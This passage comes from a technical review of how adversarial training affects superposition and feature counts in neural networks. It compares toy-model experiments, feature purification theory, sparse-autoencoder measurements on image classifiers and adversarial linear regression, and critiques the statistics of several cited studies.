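On clean inputs, a weak feature interferes little with the strong feature that shares its dimension, because its value is normally at most 0.2. But an attacker can add 0.9 to the weak feature, and the shared dimension passes that change on to the strong one. Under attack, a weak feature can therefore do as much harm as any other. This could explain why adversarial training would drop features that ordinary training keeps, and the explanation depends on amplitude as well as importance.

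### Erasure alone is no reason to drop a feature

Elimadi explains differently why the network drops features. Each weak feature that the attacker corrupts adds a penalty to the loss, and a network avoids these penalties by dropping all the weak features. Elimadi also argues that the geometry of the weak features spreads errors to other outputs. Elimadi presents both arguments as intuition, not as a derivation.

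The first part does not work for a network that has to reproduce its input. An attacker who erases a feature with value 0.2 causes a squared error of 0.04. Dropping the feature causes about the same error, and does so on clean inputs too.

The attacker can do more damage by adding to a weak feature than by erasing it. At S = 0.9, raising an absent weak feature to 0.94 produces a squared error of about 0.88 if the network reproduces the change. But adding 0.94 to a strong feature does the same damage. If every feature had its own dimension, dropping the weak ones would lose information without reducing the maximum damage the attacker could do.

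So overlap seems necessary to explain why adversarial training drops weak features. When features share dimensions, a weak feature gives the attacker another way to disturb the strong ones. Elimadi argues that dropping features reduces superposition, but on this reasoning superposition also makes those features worth dropping.

Elimadi did not run a simple control that would test this view, which is to train the network on the same strong and weak features, with the same attack, but with 100 hidden dimensions. The 70 weak features should still disappear if the network drops them because an attacker can erase them, but most should stay if it drops them because they share dimensions with other features.

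### Features that are useful and erasable

The argument from erasure is much stronger for a classifier. All the features contribute to one decision, so a feature that the attacker has reversed harms more than its own output, and giving it no weight is better than relying on it. Elimadi acknowledges that the original distinction comes from classification and that the toy version only approximates it.

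Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had already analyzed a case where some features are useful for classification but an attacker can erase them. The label y is +1 or −1. One feature equals the label with probability p, say 95%. Each of d other features follows a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean ηy, where η is small.

When d = 10,000 and η = 0.04, each weak feature has the right sign only about 52% of the time. But their average has mean 0.04y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is almost always right. An ordinary classifier that relies on the weak features gets over 99% of clean inputs right.

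An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.08, can shift each weak feature against the label and turn its mean from ηy into −ηy. The average of the weak features is then almost always wrong. Tsipras and colleagues prove, for a standard type of linear classifier, that adversarial training gives all the weak features zero weight once the attack reaches 2η. The classifier then relies only on the one strong feature and is 95% accurate.

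In this example, adversarial training gives up the most useful information in the data because an attacker can reverse it. The strong feature and the weak ones vary by about the same amount, so amplitude does not distinguish them. The weak ones are erasable because they are only slightly connected with the label. In Elimadi's data, by contrast, the erasable features are also small and matter least to the loss, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these properties.

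Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in a linear classifier that distinguishes handwritten fives from sevens, with each pixel as a feature. The ordinary classifier gave weight even to pixels only slightly correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to any pixel below a certain correlation. They estimate that a pixel helps a robust classifier roughly when its average product with the label is at least the size of the attack. An ordinary classifier trained on only a few of the best-correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one.

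These results support the first link in Elimadi's chain, from adversarial training to dropped features, at least for linear classifiers. They do not bear on the second link, because a linear classifier has no hidden layer in which features could overlap.

### Which features would go if importance varied?

Most toy experiments on robustness, including all of Gorton and Lewis's, use features of equal importance. These experiments can show how many features adversarial training removes but not which kind, because swapping any two features leaves the loss unchanged. The set of features removed depends on the random starting weights and data order, so it differs between runs.

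Elhage and colleagues trained networks whose features varied in importance. In one network, with 20 features and 5 hidden dimensions, each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. As sparsity rises, superposition begins among the less important features and gradually reaches the most important ones. But these networks were trained in the ordinary way. In their brief trial of adversarial training, Elhage and colleagues did not report which features the network lost.

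No published toy experiment appears to combine adversarial training with graded importance. Elimadi's scaled data come closest, but they also vary amplitude. The existing network with 20 features would be a convenient place to start, since its features all have the same amplitude and its last feature is about 1/900 as important as its first, the same ratio as in Elimadi's data. If its least important features disappeared under attacks one tenth the length of the input, importance would be enough to explain why the network drops them.

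The opposite test would keep Elimadi's amplitudes but divide each feature's squared error by the square of its scaling factor. The same proportional error would then count equally for strong and weak features, and the only difference between them would be that the attacker can overwhelm the weak ones. If adversarial training still dropped the 70 weak features, the result would support Elimadi's account in a way the present experiments cannot.

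## The view that adversarial training cleans features without discarding them

On both accounts so far, a robust network stores fewer features than an ordinary one. In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) propose a mechanism that lets it keep them all. They argue that ordinary training leaves a faint trace of every other feature in each neuron's weights, and that adversarial training removes these traces and changes little else. They call this removal feature purification and prove a version of it for a simple classifier.

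### A classifier with room for every feature

The inputs follow the formula

x = Mz + ξ

Here z is a list of n feature values, of which only about k are nonzero on any input. M is an n-by-n matrix whose columns M₁ to Mₙ are the directions of the features in the input, all at right angles to one another, and ξ is noise. The classifier receives x, not z. Each nonzero value has a size between 1/√k and 1 and can be positive or negative. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of all n feature values, with weights of similar size.

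The network has one hidden layer of m ReLU neurons, with m slightly larger than n, so it has no bottleneck. Each neuron takes the dot product of x with its weight vector w and outputs zero unless the absolute value of the result exceeds a threshold. The network adds up these outputs and classifies x by the sign of the total.

The threshold improves robustness by limiting which features an attacker can use. Suppose n = 10,000 and ten features are active. If a linear classifier adds up all the feature values, an attacker with a perturbation of length ε can push a little on each of the 10,000 features and shift the total by 100ε. If weak signals cannot pass the threshold, the attacker can use only the ten active features, and the total shifts by √10·ε, or about 3.2ε. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers and low-degree polynomials cannot be robust on such data, however they are trained.

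### How the unwanted weights build up

Ideally, each neuron would respond to a single feature, with w = Mⱼ. Ordinary training gets close to this. A neuron's random starting weights may slightly favour one feature, and training then strengthens that feature much faster than the rest.

But training also adds a little of every other feature. Each step moves a neuron's weights towards the average of the inputs that activate it, with the sign of each input flipped if its label is negative. The neuron's own feature is present in nearly all of these inputs, and any other feature is present in about k/n of them. All features are slightly correlated with the label, so each step adds some of every other feature, at about k/n of the strength. If every weight in the label's sum is 1, the result, up to scale, is roughly

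w ≈ Mⱼ + (k/n) × (the sum of all the other feature directions)

Allen-Zhu and Li call the second part a dense mixture. It hardly affects the output on ordinary inputs, because each input contains so few features. Ordinary training therefore does almost nothing to remove it. Even a network that starts with pure weights picks up the mixture if ordinary training continues.

### An example with 10,000 features

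A neuron might have a weight of 1 on its own feature and 0.01 on each of the 9,999 others. Each unwanted weight is tiny, but together they form a vector of length 0.01 × √9,999, or about 1, which is about the same as the weight on the neuron's own feature.

| Change to the input | Typical shift in the neuron |
|---|---|
| Its own feature appears with value 1 | 1 |
| Ten other features appear, each with value 1 or −1 | 0.03 |
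| A perturbation of length 0.1 in a random direction | 0.001 |
| A perturbation of length 0.1 along its own feature | 0.1 |
| A perturbation of length 0.1 along the mixture | 0.1 |

The ten other features together have length 3.2, over thirty times that of the perturbation, yet they shift the neuron less because they involve only ten of the unwanted weights and their effects partly cancel. The perturbation along the mixture uses all 9,999 unwanted weights, each with the sign that does the most harm.

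The mixtures in different neurons also point in almost the same direction, so one perturbation shifts all the active neurons together. If ten neurons are active, their total shifts by about 10ε, compared with 3.2ε for pure weights. Setting the unwanted weights to zero removes this weakness without changing how each neuron responds to its own feature.

### What the theorems prove

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that ordinary training gives near-perfect accuracy on clean inputs and near-zero accuracy on attacked ones. More data, much longer training and a penalty on large weights do not make the network more robust. The successful attack pushes the input along the sum of all the feature directions, against the label. It does not depend on the network's random starting weights, which could explain why adversarial examples made for one network often fool another.

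Adversarial training starts from this ordinary network and uses only attacked inputs. The network then reaches near-perfect accuracy against the attack used in training. If that attack is the fast gradient method, which takes a single gradient step, the network also resists every other perturbation of the same length.

They call the change local because it is small compared with the weights. The mixture's length relative to the pure part is k/√n, which shrinks towards zero as n grows if k stays well below √n. With n = 10,000 and k = 30, the mixture makes up about 8% of a neuron's squared length. In the worked example it makes up half, so removing it would not be a local change. Unwanted weights of 0.01 correspond to k = 100, which is too dense for the theorem.

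The proven advantage covers a narrow range. The mixture attack shifts the total by about k²ε/√n, compared with √k·ε for pure weights, so the mixture is the greater weakness only when k is above n^(1/3). The proof for adversarial training requires k below about n^0.4. For n = 10,000, k must therefore be between roughly 22 and 40 active features. In that range, the attack that the robust network provably withstands is at most about 2.5 times as large as the one that provably defeats the ordinary network. These figures are rough because the theorems hold for large n and leave constants unspecified. Allen-Zhu and Li also fix the output weights and raise the thresholds on a schedule instead of training them.

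The theorem limits how far the weights move but does not determine their final values. Allen-Zhu and Li infer from the network's robustness that the mixtures no longer have an effect. Still, the limit rules out dropping most of the features, which would require erasing the largest component of many neurons' weights.

The data also contain none of the features that Elimadi expects adversarial training to drop. The attack is always smaller than 1/√k, the smallest size an active feature can have, so it cannot erase an active feature.

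Li and Li did include features that an attacker can overwhelm. Under adversarial training from random weights, their network at first partly learns these non-robust features. Once the attack cancels their benefit, they stop growing and the robust features overtake them. Allen-Zhu and Li claim that adversarial training neither learns new robust features nor removes non-robust ones, so this result contradicts purification as a general principle. The theorems are still compatible, because they concern different data. Which mechanism matters more in a real classifier depends on how many of its useful features an attacker can overwhelm.

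### Evidence from image classifiers

Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in two image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. To study one layer of ResNet-34, they trained the whole network adversarially, froze the layers below that layer, and reset it and every layer above it to random weights. They then trained the reset layers, first normally and then adversarially.

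Ordinary training changed most neurons' weights so much that their correlation with the random starting weights was around 0.2 or less. Adversarial training changed them much less. Most neurons kept a correlation of around 0.8 or more with their weights from ordinary training, yet robust accuracy rose from 0% to over 42%.

This fits the theory, but a correlation of 0.8 still means that 36% of a neuron's squared length is new, so adversarial training may have done more than remove a faint mixture. Allen-Zhu and Li also stopped the last stage once its accuracy matched that of the first, because with longer training neurons can change so much that two of them swap places. The small change therefore partly reflects when they stopped.

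In another experiment, they rebuilt 100 images from as few of a network's learned filters as possible. This took fewer filters from robust networks than from ordinary ones, as expected if robust networks' filters are purer. When they rebuilt adversarial perturbations from the robust filters, perturbations against ordinary networks needed more filters than those against robust networks. Attacks on a dense mixture should be spread over many features, but so should attacks that exploit superposition, as they were in Gorton and Lewis's ordinary toy network. The result supports the idea that unwanted overlap makes networks vulnerable, but it cannot show whether training or a shortage of dimensions caused the overlap.

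In the theory, purification barely lowers clean accuracy. In ResNet-34, adversarial training starting from ordinary weights lowered clean accuracy from 93.9% to between 65.5% and 83.9%, depending on the attack, so something other than purification must account for that loss.

### Purification in pre-training

Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, analyse similar data, but they study which weights give the lowest loss instead of following gradient descent. Their networks have many more neurons than features. Many such networks come close to the lowest ordinary loss with neurons that each mix several features, but a network comes close to the lowest loss under attack only if nearly every neuron carries just one feature.

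Any one of a mixed neuron's features can activate it, and the attacker can then use its other features too, including those absent from the input. When each neuron carries one feature, the attacker can use only the features that are present. Xing and colleagues therefore explain purification differently. Their account requires only that the ordinary loss hardly distinguishes mixed neurons from pure ones, not that ordinary training favours the mixed ones.

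If adversarial training purifies the hidden layers, a new output layer trained in the ordinary way should inherit their robustness. Xing and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, keeping the pre-trained hidden layers and training a new output layer:

| Pre-training of hidden layers | Training of output layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 95.5% | 0.1% |
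| Ordinary | Adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial | Ordinary | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 83.6% | 48.4% |

Adversarial pre-training without class labels worked nearly as well. The network learned to recognise whether two altered images came from the same original, and it reached 39.3% robust accuracy with an ordinary output layer.

Most of the robustness comes from the hidden layers, but this does not show how they became robust, because hidden layers that had dropped their non-robust features would also pass on robustness. Xing and colleagues offer more direct evidence with pictures of the first layer's filters. The filters contain fewer colours after adversarial training, but the pictures do not measure how many features the network kept.

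Dense mixtures might even prevent a network from learning some features. *Revisiting the Relationship between Adversarial and Clean Training* (Zhou and Pei, 2025) considers images whose class can be identified from either of two features. Most images contain both, so a network that has learned one feature can already classify them. Learning the second helps with the remaining images, but it also adds a new mixture that adversarial training has not yet cleaned. An attacker can use this mixture against every image that contains the second feature. If enough images contain both, learning the second feature raises the total loss under attack, so training does not push the network to learn it.

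Zhou and Pei illustrate this with chosen values, not measurements from a network, and they misdescribe k as the number of classes. Their argument still suggests that the starting point matters, because adversarial training from random weights could miss features that an ordinary network has already learned and that purification would preserve. Allen-Zhu and Li's results are consistent with a small effect. When adversarial training of ResNet-34 started from the weights of an ordinarily trained network instead of random ones, clean accuracy ended 0.9 to 2.1 points higher, with almost the same robust accuracy. The additional training could also explain the difference.

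### Overlap from training and overlap from too few dimensions

A neuron can respond to several features without those features interfering with each other. Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions can make every neuron respond to several features while the directions stay perpendicular.

Dense mixtures, by contrast, cause overlap. In the worked example, any two feature directions in the hidden layer have a cosine of about 0.5, even though the layer has 10,000 dimensions, enough for all 10,000 features to be at right angles. Removing the mixtures would reduce the overlap to zero and the sum of squared weights divided by m from 2 to 1. This second drop would look like a loss of superposition, even though the network had kept every feature.

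Training can make features share neurons in other ways too. The review *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) describes a proof by Lecomte and colleagues that random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron even when there are more neurons than features.

Unlike superposition in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, dense mixtures do not help the network on ordinary data. A robust version of Allen-Zhu and Li's classifier is just as accurate on that data, but gradient descent does not find it without adversarial training. Adversarial training can therefore remove the overlap without losing features or clean accuracy.

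This view cannot be fully true when the n features outnumber the bottleneck's m dimensions. A network that keeps all n features at full length must then keep some overlap between them. Adversarial training could remove any overlap beyond that minimum, but to reduce it further the network would have to shorten some weight vectors or drop features.

The toy networks may have little excess overlap to remove. A network that fills its dimensions with antipodal pairs already has the lowest possible total squared overlap for the number of features it stores. The networks also lack the cause that Allen-Zhu and Li identify, a single label correlated with every feature. Each output has to reproduce one feature, and the features are independent, so ordinary training has little reason to mix in the others. Some classifiers also avoid the problem, such as those Stevinson and colleagues trained with as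 many dimensions as classes. Purification is therefore unlikely to explain the halved interference in Gorton and Lewis's robust toy network. It is more plausible in wide classifiers, where many features contribute to the same label.

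## The view that the effect depends on task difficulty and network width

Purification needs a layer with room for all of its features, and the toy networks in the earlier experiments lacked it. The effect of adversarial training may therefore depend on network width. Leonard Bereska and colleagues tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* by training image classifiers of many widths on tasks of varying difficulty. Adversarial training raised their estimate of the number of features when the task was easy for the network's width and lowered it when the task was hard.

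They call these outcomes the abundance regime and the scarcity regime. They suggest that a network with spare width can add features that defend against attacks, while a network with too little width has to prune features.

### Effective features

To estimate how many features a layer carries, Bereska and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, wider network that learns to rewrite the layer's activations as a combination of a few active components. If h holds the layer's m activations, then

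z = ReLU(Ah + b)
h′ = Aᵀz

Each row of A is the direction of one component, and z holds the components' activations. Training minimises ‖h − h′‖² + λΣᵢzᵢ, where the λ term keeps most of the zᵢ at zero.

The next step is to add up each component's activation over many inputs and divide by the grand total. This gives the component's share, pᵢ. The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

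F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here is an example with four components and four inputs:

| Component | Activation on each input | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1, 0, 1 | 4 | 1/2 |
| B | 0, 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 1/4 |
| C | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1/8 |
| D | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1/8 |

The entropy is 1.21, so F is about 3.4. Four equal shares would give F = 4, and a single component with all the activation would give F = 1. Rare and weak components therefore contribute less to F than common and strong ones.

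Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the number of neurons the layer would need to represent its features without interference, and they treat F/m above 1 as superposition. This interpretation is loose, because the four components above would still need four dimensions to avoid interference, even though F is 3.4. But F can never exceed the number of components in use, so if F is above m, some components must overlap. If those components correspond to real features, the features must overlap too. Overlap is also possible when F is below m.

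F can also rise without any new features. If the totals in the table became 2, 2, 2 and 2, F would rise from 3.4 to 4 because the layer would use the same components more evenly.

### Validation on toy networks

To check the measure, Bereska and colleagues trained 100 toy networks with 20 features, 5 hidden dimensions and sparsities from 0.001 to 0.999. For each network, they calculated superposition from the weights. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder with 40 components on 10,000 of the network's hidden vectors and estimated superposition from the autoencoder alone. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.94. When they applied the sum of squared weights to the autoencoder in the same way, they got values between 0.1 and 0.7 instead of the expected 1 to 4.

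So F ranks toy networks well by superposition when the differences come from sparsity. But none of the 100 networks was adversarially trained, and adversarial training could also change how large and how even the activations are. A more relevant check would be to estimate F for robust toy networks, whose features can be counted from the weights.

The result also depends on the autoencoder's settings. In a small network with 64 hidden units, F levelled off as the autoencoder grew if λ was at least 0.1. At λ = 0.01 it kept growing, because a large autoencoder with a weak penalty splits single features into several components. At λ = 10 the penalty suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend comparing values of F obtained with the same settings and not treating any one value as a literal count.

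### The experiments on image classifiers

Bereska and colleagues used fully connected networks (MLPs), convolutional networks (CNNs, which slide small filters across the image) and ResNet-18. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They varied the difficulty by using 2, 3, 5 or 10 classes. Width ranged from 8 to 512 hidden units in MLPs, 8 to 64 filters in CNNs, and a quarter to twice the ordinary width in ResNet-18.

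Training used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes many small gradient steps and pulls the perturbation back whenever it exceeds a set limit. The stated attack sizes (ε, usually the limit on the change to each pixel) were 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Every autoencoder had four times as many components as the layer had units, and used λ = 0.1.

| Networks | Effective features after adversarial training |
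|---|---|
| Two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Three classes | More at ε = 0.1, fewer than at the start by ε = 0.3 |
| Ten classes | Up to 60% fewer, especially in early layers |
| 8 hidden units or 8 filters, any number of classes | Fewer |
| 512 hidden units or 64 filters, even with ten classes | More |
| ResNet-18, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18, late layers | Up to four times as many |

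To compare networks, Bereska and colleagues fitted a straight line to F against ε and divided its slope by the value of F at ε = 0. A slope of −2 means a loss of 60% by ε = 0.3. Each step up their four-step difficulty scale lowered the slope by 0.745, which means losing a further 22% of the original features by ε = 0.3. In networks with one hidden layer, the slope rose by 0.220 for each unit of log width. If the logarithm is natural, going from 8 to 512 hidden units raises the slope by 0.9, which means keeping an additional 27% of the original features at ε = 0.3.

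Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, had a similar effect in a separate experiment. It reduced F by up to half, and narrow networks were more sensitive to it than wide ones. Bereska and colleagues suggest that each feature has to occupy several units to remain represented when some are switched off, which leaves room for fewer features. The same could happen when narrow networks are trained against attacks.

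The reason a wide network would add features is less clear. Suppose four pixels carry the same information about the class. If a readout uses only one of them, an attacker can shift it by ε. If the attack has a limited total length, averaging all four pixels halves the shift, because the attacker must divide the perturbation among them. But with a separate limit on each pixel, the attacker can change all four by ε, which also shifts the average by ε. This kind of redundancy therefore doesn't explain the gains under Bereska and colleagues' attacks. They call the new features defensive but don't identify any. They propose training one autoencoder on an ordinary and a robust network together, which could show whether the new features are variants of the old ones or replace them.

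### More features need not mean more overlap

Bereska and colleagues present the abundance regime as contradicting the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. If F fairly measures the number of features, the regime does contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces that number. But a wide layer may be able to add features without making them overlap. If F rose from 100 to 200 in a layer of 512 units, the layer would still be well below the paper's threshold for superposition. The paper's plots show F relative to its starting value, so they do not show whether a layer crossed that threshold.

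A layer can also use fewer dimensions than its width allows. Stevinson and colleagues report that ordinary weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can confine a classifier's representation to so few dimensions that its classes overlap even without a bottleneck. Whether the wide networks had dimensions to spare therefore has to be measured, not inferred from their width alone.

### Problems with the numbers

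The figures for ResNet-18 are inconsistent. Its slope rises by 31 per unit of log width and approaches 80 at double width, so it should be nearly 60 at ordinary width. Over the stated range of ε, that slope would mean about 19 times as many features, but Bereska and colleagues report at most a fourfold increase in any layer. Their attack on CIFAR-10 also takes ten steps of 2/255, which can change a pixel by at most 0.08, so an attack that starts from the original image cannot reach even the smallest stated limit of 0.1.

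Both problems would disappear if the CIFAR-10 attacks were really about a tenth of the stated size. At the usual attack size for this dataset, 8/255 or about 0.03, a slope of 60 would mean nearly three times as many features. It is only a guess that the attacks were smaller than stated, but until someone checks, the slopes for ResNet-18 should not be compared with those for the smaller networks.

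The ResNet-18 trend is also based on only four widths. Bereska and colleagues report t = 15.7 and R² = 0.929, but in an ordinary regression through four points, an R² of 0.929 gives t = 5.1, which raises the p-value from 0.004 to 0.04. They weighted the points by their uncertainty, which may explain the mismatch.

The comparison between datasets has a similar problem. Slopes were on average 1.467 lower on Fashion-MNIST than on MNIST, with a stated uncertainty of 0.156. If that is the standard error, t should be about −9.4, but the reported t is −2.405. That t and the reported effect size of −0.85 both fit a comparison of eight pairs with a standard error of 0.61. With that standard error, the 95% interval runs from about −2.9 to just below zero, so the evidence that the harder dataset lowers the slope is weak.

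More important for the main claim, each fitted line combines counts from clean and attacked inputs. The attacks used for measurement get stronger along with those used in training, and attacked inputs can activate more components even if the network stays the same. Gorton and Lewis found that PGD attacks raised the average number of active components in the last stage of ResNet-18 from 126 to 351. Some of the apparent growth in features could therefore come from the inputs, and fitting the lines to counts from clean inputs alone would show how much.

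Bereska and colleagues also weight each layer by its number of parameters when they average over layers. About three quarters of ResNet-18's parameters are in its last stage, so losses in early layers barely affect its average. In their MLPs with several layers, the first layer has over 90% of the parameters. The averages therefore mostly reflect the last stage of ResNet-18 but the first layer of the MLPs.

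They list several patterns they cannot explain. The gap between clean and attacked counts is sometimes large and sometimes negligible. MLPs trained on two classes occasionally have fewer features than those trained on three, contrary to the trend. The layer that loses the most features is the first in MLPs but the second in CNNs. The results are also statistically clearer for CNNs (p below 0.02) than for MLPs (p around 0.09). A straight line fits F poorly where it rises and then falls, as it does with three classes.

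Still, most of these problems concern the size of the effects. Wider networks moved towards gaining features in MLPs, CNNs and ResNet-18, and a bias could produce that pattern only if it depended on width.

### Robust networks on ImageNet

Gorton and Lewis also used sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18, but concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition. They studied networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, against L2 attacks of size 0, 1, 3 and 5.

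They trained autoencoders on the outputs of the network's four stages, with eight times as many components as the layer had dimensions. (The stage widths they report, 256 to 2,048, are those of the larger ResNet-50. The last stage of ResNet-18 has 512.) Each autoencoder kept only its k most active components, with k set to 8, 16 or 32. At every k, the autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

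Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition. They argue that a network with more superposition has more features to model and more of them active at once, and that the features overlap more densely, which makes them harder to tell apart. They acknowledge that the error is a proxy, but could think of no other change to the network that would lower it.

An autoencoder can reconstruct one layer better than another even when neither has any superposition. Suppose two layers each have 100 dimensions and 100 features, all at right angles to one another. One layer activates 32 features at a time and the other activates 16, all equally strongly. If the autoencoder has learned these features and keeps 16 components, it loses half of the first layer's squared activation and none of the second's. Robust networks might therefore be easier to reconstruct because they activate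 fewer features on each image, whether or not those features overlap less.

Gorton and Lewis's second piece of evidence from the same architecture is that PGD increased the number of active components. The one-step attack raised the number in the last stage by only 2%. They suggest that an attack with many steps is better at exploiting interference that builds up across layers. But images far from the autoencoder's training data could also activate more components because the autoencoder fits them badly.

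### Why the two studies can disagree

| | Bereska and colleagues | Gorton and Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Images | CIFAR-10, 10 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
| Autoencoder | Fixed penalty, 4 times the layer's width | Fixed number of active components, 8 times the layer's width |
| Activations | No rescaling described | Standardised for each network |
| Measure | Entropy of activation shares | Reconstruction error |
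| Result for robust networks | Early layers lose features, late layers gain them | Lower error, read as less superposition |

Both studies could be right. Stevinson and colleagues note that an ImageNet ResNet-18 must distinguish 1,000 classes using 512 dimensions, while a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 of ordinary width has 512 dimensions for 10 classes. On Bereska and colleagues' account, the ImageNet network is therefore much more likely to be in the scarcity regime, where features should disappear. This explanation works best for the network's last stage, because earlier layers do not have a direction for each class.

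The measures could also give conflicting results for the same network. F depends on how many components a layer uses over the whole dataset, while the reconstruction error depends largely on how many it uses at once. Suppose a layer has 400 equally common features and activates 8 at a time. Then F is 400, and an autoencoder that keeps 8 components can reconstruct the layer perfectly if the features do not interfere. If a layer instead has 40 features and activates 20 at a time, F is only 40, but the same autoencoder loses 60% of the layer's squared activation. If adversarial training made features more numerous and more specialised, Bereska and colleagues would find a higher F, and Gorton and Lewis would find a lower reconstruction error.

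The scale of the activations also matters, because with a fixed penalty a change of scale alone can change F. Gorton and Lewis standardised the activations because they differed slightly between networks trained against different attacks. For a component of length 1, the best zᵢ is the feature's activation minus λ/2, so at λ = 0.1 the autoencoder sets zᵢ to zero for any activation below 0.05. Consider a layer with four equally common features at right angles, two with activation 0.5 and two with 0.05. The autoencoder detects only the stronger pair, and F is 2. If every activation doubles, the layer still represents the same features, but the autoencoder also detects the weaker pair and F rises to 2.4.

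Larger activations could therefore look like extra features, and smaller ones like lost features. If adversarial training changes the scale of activations differently in early and late layers, or in narrow and wide networks, that difference could produce some of the pattern that Bereska and colleagues found. Nobody has published a comparison that applies both measures to the same networks with standardised activations.

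### Deep, narrow networks

In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2022) adversarially trained more than 1,200 networks. Among networks that needed the same amount of computation, the deeper, narrower ones were more robust, up to a point. This is the opposite of what we would expect if superposition makes networks vulnerable and narrow layers need more of it.

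One reply to this objection is that narrow networks need not have more superposition. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, they might have about as much superposition, however the neurons are arranged. With equal computation, the narrower, deeper network might even have less, because it can have more neurons. The computation in a layer grows roughly with the square of its width, so halving the width allows four times as many layers and twice as many neurons.

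The counterargument is that superposition occurs within a layer, so if each layer has to carry a certain amount of information about the image, a narrow layer has to carry more per neuron. This is a good point about residual networks such as Huang and colleagues', because their layers all read from and add to a shared set of channels, and extra depth doesn't widen that set.

But none of these networks was narrow for its task. The smallest network with the proportions Huang and colleagues prefer still has 192 channels in its last stage, for CIFAR-10's ten classes. Their result is evidence against the idea that features per neuron alone determine robustness, but it is little evidence about networks that are too narrow for their task. Robustness also fell rapidly once networks became deeper and narrower than the best shape. Too little width would explain this, though very deep networks may be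 harder to train for other reasons.

Two of their other findings fit less well with the idea that spare width allows a better defence. When they varied width alone, across 512 networks, they found no substantial correlation between width and robustness. The most robust networks also tended to be relatively narrow in the last stage, where Bereska and colleagues' ResNet-18 gained the most features. Those extra features may appear alongside robustness without contributing much to it.

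### Toy bottlenecks as a shortage of width

Toy networks such as those of Gorton and Lewis and of Elimadi, with five features for every dimension, fall well within the scarcity regime. Experiments on them could not have found the abundance regime, because a toy network has exactly n features to reproduce and no useful ones to add once it has stored them all. Even with 100 dimensions, adversarial training could at most leave the number of stored features unchanged.

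Whether a toy network has enough room for its features depends on sparsity as well as width. Elimadi's networks kept every feature on the sparsest data, even under adversarial training. Bereska and colleagues measure difficulty by the number of classes and the choice of dataset, neither of which shows how many features are active at once. They also give no formula for the ratio of difficulty to width at which losses should turn into gains, so their account cannot yet predict the result for a new network.

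Stevinson and colleagues' classifiers would allow a cleaner test of the scarcity regime. They inserted a bottleneck just before the output layer of vision transformers and varied its width from 20 to 100 dimensions for the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The output weights show each class's direction, so overlap can be measured without a sparse autoencoder. If adversarial training reduces overlap because width is scarce, the reduction should be largest at 20 dimensions and shrink as the bottleneck widens.

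## Whether fewer features per dimension means fewer features

Competing accounts differ on whether adversarial training makes a network discard features. Most of the evidence from toy models relies on features per dimension, which cannot show whether features were discarded. The score falls whether weight vectors vanish or just get shorter, and it stays the same if they only change direction.

Suppose a network with n = 100 features and m = 20 dimensions stores every feature with a squared length of 1, which gives 5 features per dimension. Shortening all 100 vectors to a squared length of 0.8 lowers features per dimension to 4, and so does dropping 20 features while leaving the other 80 unchanged. Leaving aside biases and interference, the network with shorter vectors outputs 80% of each feature's value, so its squared error is 4% of the feature's squared value. The network that drops 20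 features has no error on the 80 it keeps and 100% error on the rest, an average of 20%.

The score can fall without the network losing any features. Part of a weight vector's length may serve only to offset the negative bias that suppresses interference. If adversarial training reduced that interference, the network could work with smaller biases and shorter vectors. If each vector's squared length fell from 1.1 to 1, the score would fall from 5.5 to 5.

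### Why an attack favours shorter weight vectors

Linear regression predicts a number y as β·x, where β is a list of coefficients. A perturbation of length ε can shift the prediction by at most ε‖β‖, and the attacker chooses the direction that adds to the existing error. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, therefore write the loss under attack exactly, as the average of

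(|y − β·x| + ε‖β‖)²

Multiplying this out gives a term ε²‖β‖², which also appears in ridge regression, a standard method that accepts a slightly worse fit in return for smaller coefficients. It also gives a term 2ε‖β‖·|y − β·x|, which ridge regression lacks and which penalizes large coefficients more where the prediction is already wrong.

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) solves the problem for a mixture of clean and attacked inputs, with unlimited data and independent features of equal variance. The best solution multiplies every coefficient by the same factor and drops none. If the features and the noise in y have variance 1, the vector of true coefficients has length 1, ε = 0.5, and clean and attacked inputs have equal weight, the factor is about 0.74. If every ‖Wᵢ‖² in a toy network shrank by this factor, the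 network would still store all its features but would seem to have lost about a quarter of them.

This result depends on how the attack is limited. If the attacker can change each input by up to ε separately, the largest shift in the prediction is ε times the sum of the absolute coefficients. The loss then resembles that of the lasso, which sets some coefficients to exactly zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients, Ribeiro and colleagues found that adversarial training with this limit and the lasso gave almost identical coefficients. So a limit on each input favours dropping features. The toy experiments instead limit the total length of the change, which favours shrinking features. Many pixels lost all their weight in the classifier of handwritten fives and sevens, where the attack had a limit on each pixel.

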